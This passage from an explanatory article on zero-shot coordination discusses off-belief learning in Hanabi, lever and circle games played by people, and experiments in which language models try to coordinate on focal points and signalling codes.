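Assuming that hints are random is pessimistic, so the method adds further levels. The second level interprets past actions as if a first-level agent had chosen them, the third assumes a second-level agent, and so on. These levels reintroduce conventions, but every designer builds them up from the same starting point. In Hanabi results collected by Forkel and colleagues, the original fourth-level agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play.

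The same assumption hurts performance in lever games. Muglich and colleagues point out that off-belief learning fails in the repeated three-lever game, where other-play succeeds. An agent that assumes its partner's unseen pull was random has no reason to prefer any lever, so it also chooses at random.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (October 2026) measures how far such agents, and people, rely on more than the literal content of hints. For every card played in Hanabi, it computes the chance that the play would fail, given only the visible cards and what the hints literally established. It then subtracts the actual failure rate. The average difference was 1.6 percentage points for first-level agents, 21.7 for fifth-level agents and 26.2 for people on a public Hanabi site. Most of the fifth-level figure comes from the rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable.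 Cards played straight after such a hint had a predicted failure rate of 41% and an actual rate of 0.8%.

People and agents differed most when a hint about one card led the partner to play another. Humans made 193 such plays after a colour hint, all with cards that no hint had touched. Based on the hints' literal meaning, the chance of failure was 69.6%, but the actual failure rate was 5.7%. Fifth-level agents rarely attempted these plays. The site's players teach each other this technique and call it a finesse. It resembles the fifth-card code, in which a hint also leads to the play of a card it doesn't describe. Off-belief learning therefore seems to suppress a kind of convention that experienced people find useful, perhaps because a hint assumed to come from a fixed base policy can't carry such a message.

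The measure is limited evidence of convention, because a partner who chooses to hint at playable cards also produces a positive difference. The players on the site had learned a published system, so they don't represent people in general. A larger difference also doesn't mean better play. The fifth-level agents averaged 24.16 points and the people averaged 18.52.

The study also blocked the agents from using particular conventions. Blocking the eight largest one at a time lowered the score by amounts that added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. Agents could evidently make up for losing one convention by using others. This makes arbitrary codes harder to remove by hand, because a designer who forbids one may see little change in how the agents play.

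### When the players see different games

All of these methods assume common knowledge of the game, meaning that both players know the payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on. Designers who build separate simulators of the same street or warehouse are unlikely to meet this condition exactly.

The case for the odd lever doesn't depend on the other nine being exactly equal. Suppose that the nine better levers pay slightly different amounts, all close to 1. If both players see the exact payoffs, the game has no symmetries left, and both pull the highest-paying lever. But if each player sees the payoffs with errors larger than those differences, each may see a different lever at the top, and they are back to matching about one time in nine. As long as the errors are well below 0.1, both can still recognise the lever that pays 0.9. The economist Eric van Damme made a similar argument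 in 1997, that even slight uncertainty about payoffs may be reason enough to choose the odd option. *Computing Game Symmetries* applies this argument to its game with colours.

Anwar, Pandian and colleagues study this problem in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024), using a game with three levers whose true payoffs vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Each player sees the payoffs with its own random errors, and they lose 2 if they choose different levers. The paper treats the true payoffs as a hidden part of a larger game and each player's flawed description of them as a private observation. If both players know how the payoffs and errors arise, they have common knowledge of the larger game, and other-play applies to it as before.

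Agents trained with one fixed level of error coordinated well with partners that had the same level. When the levels differed, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse information. Anwar and colleagues then trained agents across many levels of error and let them play 16 rounds, in which each saw the other's previous pull. A pair with one perfectly informed agent and one very poorly informed agent did about as well as two perfectly informed agents. The extra training made little difference in the single-round game, where a badly informed player cannot learn from a better-informed one. It also helped little when only one agent had received it.

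The larger game still rests on common knowledge, but of how errors arise rather than of the payoffs. Agents in the 16-round game coped well when they knew their partner's level of error only roughly, and when they had trained on the wrong distribution of payoffs. These results are encouraging, but the game was very simple, and all the agents agreed on what a lever was and which three were available.

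## What people and language models do when options have names

Strangers who share a language and a culture can often coordinate in ways that the lever game rules out. In a problem from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), two people have to meet in New York but have not agreed on a place. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) reports that the most common answer was Grand Central Station. Any other place would have worked equally well if both had chosen it, but Grand Central stands out to people who know the city, which makes it a focal point.

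Finding a focal point takes more than naming whatever comes to mind. In experiments, people asked to name the same whole number as a partner most often chose 1, but 1 was not the most common answer when people were asked to name any number.

If the levers had numbers that both players could see, they could both pull lever 1 and earn more than the odd lever pays. A red mark on one lever would also work if both players relied on it. Suppose each player pulls the marked lever with probability *r* and otherwise picks at random among the other eight that pay 1. The expected reward is *r*² + (1 − *r*)²/8, which exceeds 0.9 only if *r* is above about 95%. If one player in ten prefers a lucky number or the middle lever, the odd lever is still the better choice for both.

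### Two accounts of how people reason

Level-k reasoning, which resembles the K-level training described earlier, is one of two main accounts of how people coordinate when labels don't help. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level responds to the level below, so in the lever game everyone above level 0 pulls one of the nine levers that pay 1.

In team reasoning, a player asks "What should we do?", works out which rule would serve both players best, and follows it. Without labels, the best rule is to pull the odd lever. The player doesn't first predict what the partner will do. This makes the theory controversial in economics, where explanations normally start from each individual's reasons and expectations.

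Seeing someone pull the odd lever wouldn't show which account is right. Bardsley and Ule point out that level-k players may first sort their options into groups. If they see only two choices in the lever game, "the odd one" and "any of the others", a random partner picks each half the time. The odd lever then earns 0.45 on average and the other group about 0.06, so level-k players pull the odd lever too.

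Hu and colleagues also tried K-level training in Hanabi, without success. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) made a version work by training all the levels at the same time. Their agents played well with unfamiliar partners. The method needs no list of symmetries, but agents trained with it would still avoid the odd lever in the lever game.

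### Three circles in Trento

The closest test of the lever game with people is in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017). In it, 126 students at the University of Trento each played 18 games with anonymous partners, and faced no partner more than twice. In each game, both players chose one of three circles, which showed how many euros each player would earn if they both chose it. If they chose different circles, they earned nothing. Two of the circles were equivalent and the third was unique. The students got no feedback until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen game.

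The circles all had the same colour, but both players saw them in the same positions, so a player could have tried a rule such as "choose the left one". However, only nine of the 126 students chose some positions significantly more often than others.

Team reasoning predicts the unique circle in all 18 games. These seven show how far the students' choices varied:

| Equivalent circles | Unique circle | Share choosing the unique circle |
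|---|---|---|
| 10 each, in both | 9 each | 13.5% |
| 10 each, in both | 9 for one, 8 for the other | 11.9% |
| 10 and 9, or 9 and 10 | 8 for one, 7 for the other | 1.6% |
| 10 and 9, or 9 and 10 | 8 each | 43.7% |
| 10 and 9, or 9 and 10 | 9 each | 69.0% |
| 11 and 9, or 9 and 11 | 10 each | 88.9% |
| 10 each, in both | 11 each | 96.0% |

The first row describes a lever game with three levers. Two players who both choose the unique circle earn €9 each, while two who choose at random between the other levers earn €5 each on average. Yet only 13.5% of students chose the unique circle, well below the third expected by chance. Pairs matched 30 times out of 63, so players averaged less than €4.80.

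The students who avoided the unique circle were right to, given how their partners chose. When the alternatives are two equivalent circles worth 10 each, the unique circle, worth 9, is the better choice only if the partner picks it more than about 36% of the time. The threshold in the original lever game is 11%, because a player who avoids the odd lever has to guess among nine others. In that game, a 13.5% chance that the partner pulls the odd lever would be just enough to justify pulling it.

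Faillo and colleagues suggest that some people don't recognise the least attractive option as the best one to agree on. This has some support from an experiment in which players sent each other written recommendations, because very few messages mentioned the difficulty of coordinating on one of two equivalent options. Some players may instead see the reason to choose the unique circle but expect their partners to miss it. The Trento choices alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

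Level-k reasoning predicts choices poorly in other rows. When the equivalent circles pay 11 and 9, a level-1 player chooses the 11 and no higher level chooses the circle that pays 10 each, but 88.9% of students chose that circle. Over all 18 games, the results differed from chance in the direction that team reasoning predicts in 11 games, and in the direction that level-k predicts in 12. Most students seem to have changed their approach from game to game, so they didn't divide neatly into team reasoners and level-k reasoners.

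Team reasoning was weaker when both of the other circles paid each player more than the unique one, as in the lever game. Paying both players equally in the unique circle strengthened team reasoning. Raising that circle's lower payment from 7 to 8, so that each player got 8, increased its share of choices from 1.6% to 43.7%.

Conflicting interests can also make labels less useful for coordination. In an earlier experiment, students in Chicago coordinated well by choosing "Sears Tower" over "AT&T Building" when both options paid both players the same. When each option paid a different player slightly more, they matched no more often than chance. A later study with a different presentation found a smaller drop.

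### Amsterdam and Nottingham

Adding more equivalent options strengthens the case for the unique one. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) used games in which four options paid 10 and one paid 9. Two players who each pick at random among the four earn 2.5 on average. In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the 9 in games of this type, but in Nottingham people chose all the options about equally often.

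The researchers suspected that other questions in the same sessions caused the difference. In Amsterdam, the focal points in those questions were odd ones out, which may have prompted people to look for an odd one out among the payoffs too. If so, people can learn to see the 9 as a solution, but many won't see it unprompted.

Bardsley and Ule tested a game that the economist Herbert Gintis described in 2003, in which the two accounts predict different choices even if players group their options. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount. Otherwise, both lose the larger number. Against a random partner, the best choices are 2 and 3, with an expected loss of 5.2, compared with 8 for choosing 10. But the pair does best if both choose 10.

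Of 44 people in Amsterdam, 64% chose 10 and only 7% chose 2 or 3. When a computer picked the partner's number at random, 14% chose 10, so people evidently don't treat a human partner as random. But this is weaker evidence against level-k reasoning than it seems, because few people found the best response even to the computer. Their most common choice against the computer was 1, which is never better than 2 against a random partner.

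The number 10 might also have attracted people because it is the highest. In a second experiment, the best number to match on was 7, 8 or 5, depending on the group, and finding it took some arithmetic. About half of each group still chose the best number, while 4% to 25% made the choice that level-k predicts.

These results fit the Trento data better than they first seem to. The number that was best for both players also offered the biggest prize, so nobody had to pass over a larger payoff to coordinate. People often find a joint solution when it looks attractive, but in the lever game they have to accept one that looks worse than nine alternatives.

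### Language models and shared culture

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave language models the questions from the 2010 experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They scored agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, times the number of options. Random answers score 1, and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

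The main comparison covered Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. As a group, these models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions when told to coordinate, but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models agreed more within their own family. On the Nottingham questions, the Llama models scored 2.50 with each other and the Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people.

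One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first, even though the experimenters shuffled the order between runs. Choosing the first option is a version of "pull lever 1", and it fails when two players see the options in different orders. When advised to pick an option unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. They then agreed with each other more often, but this would not help them match a person who picks Florida.

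The most effective prompt told each model that it came from Nottingham or Amsterdam and had a human partner from the same city. On the coordination questions, this prompt raised the Qwen models' score from 1.92 to 2.80 for Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 for Nottingham. It gives the models information about their partner that strangers in the lever game don't have.

Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the two GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement. The larger model often wrote longer and longer justifications that ended with it choosing the first option on the list.

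### Levers for language models

The questions about places and times reward a model for choosing any option that others will also choose. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* instead uses games in which an obvious label may be missing or misleading. Some agents chose each move based on a written description of the game, while others wrote a program in advance for both roles. All were told to do well with independently developed partners.

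The repeated lever game with private numbering has five levers, each paying 1, and lasts ten rounds. Players who pull at random until they match, and then stay on that lever, would average about 6.4 points. When each model played with a copy of itself, choosing move by move, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08 and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24. This was one of only two games out of nine in which neither model often failed badly. Because the game has no odd lever, it tests whether agents can build on a lucky match but not whether they would accept a lower payoff to get a match.

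Another game included one lever with a payoff of 1.01 and another marked with a big red arrow. Level-k reasoning, team reasoning and self-play all favour the 1.01 lever, because it is unique and has the highest payoff. But the arrow is also easy to single out, and the difference in payoff is tiny. Among the agents that wrote programs, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the 1.01 lever, and most of the others switched between the two. Adding a label therefore made a game with an obvious solution harder, because it gave the players a second solution.

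### Cat and Dog

A version of the earlier cat-and-dog game is closer to the lever game's central choice. Alice can now let Bob see the animal by removing a wall, for a penalty of 5 points instead of 3. Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5, so it corresponds to the odd lever. Signaling with the light has no penalty, and it earns 10 points if both players use the same code and loses 10 if they don't.

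The models often assumed that one code was natural, but they disagreed about which. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that neither code was inherently better, then chose "light on means cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog. Programs also disagreed. Some put cat before dog and on before off, and so matched cat with a lit bulb. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, and matched cat with an unlit bulb.

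The table gives average scores for the program-writing agents. Both roles come from one program in the "own program" column and from different models' programs in the other columns. The shared instruction is to avoid arbitrary conventions.

| Model | Cat and Dog, own program | Cat and Dog, other models | Cat and Dog, other models, with instruction | Repeated levers, other models | Repeated levers, other models, with instruction |
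|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 0.68 | 3.94 | 4.29 | 4.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | −3.03 | 4.50 | 6.05 | 6.09 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | −1.63 | 4.72 | 5.78 | 6.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | 1.20 | 4.72 | 6.20 | 6.28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | 0.26 | 4.44 | 5.15 | 6.27 |

Without the instruction, the Cat and Dog scores follow the same pattern as self-play in the lever game. They are near-perfect when a program plays with a copy of itself and poor when it plays with a different program. Each agent wrote a private code into its program instead of developing one over training runs.

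Choosing move by move didn't solve the problem. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made things worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. The rest of the time, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to work out which animal it had seen.

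More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, apparently because it became more likely to assume a shared code. But Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 0% of the time at low effort and 74% at high effort. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 6% to 11%.

Larger or newer models weren't reliably better either. The small Qwen3-14B almost always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned on the light. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option much less often than the older GPT-5.2. Related models differed so much that these results are a poor basis for predicting how later ones will behave.

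### An instruction that everyone shares

The shared instruction is a short text that developers could agree to give all their agents. It tells an agent to reject a plan if an equivalent signalling code could replace the plan's own, or if two interchangeable players could swap roles. This puts the idea behind other-play into words without requiring anyone to list the symmetries first.

In Cat and Dog, the instruction worked well. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 both scored exactly 5 with copies of themselves when choosing move by move. In a later test, all 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5, though each pairing played only five games. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games was much less reliable. The instruction also led agents that wrote programs to consistently choose the 1.01 lever over the red arrow.

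The instruction lowered scores when agents had time to develop a code together. In a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 without the instruction. With it, both took the safe option every round and scored 50. In another game, two players had to cross a fragile bridge one at a time. The instruction made Grok 4.1 Fast more likely to get stuck, with each copy waiting for the other to go first, but its average score rose because the bridge collapsed less often.

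The instruction can also make programs abandon a convention they already share. One small card game has two equally good codes worth 10 and a safe choice worth 8. Without the instruction, programs from different models averaged 9.53, because nearly all of them matched the letter A with card 1 and C with card 2. With it, they averaged 7.10, less than the safe choice is worth.
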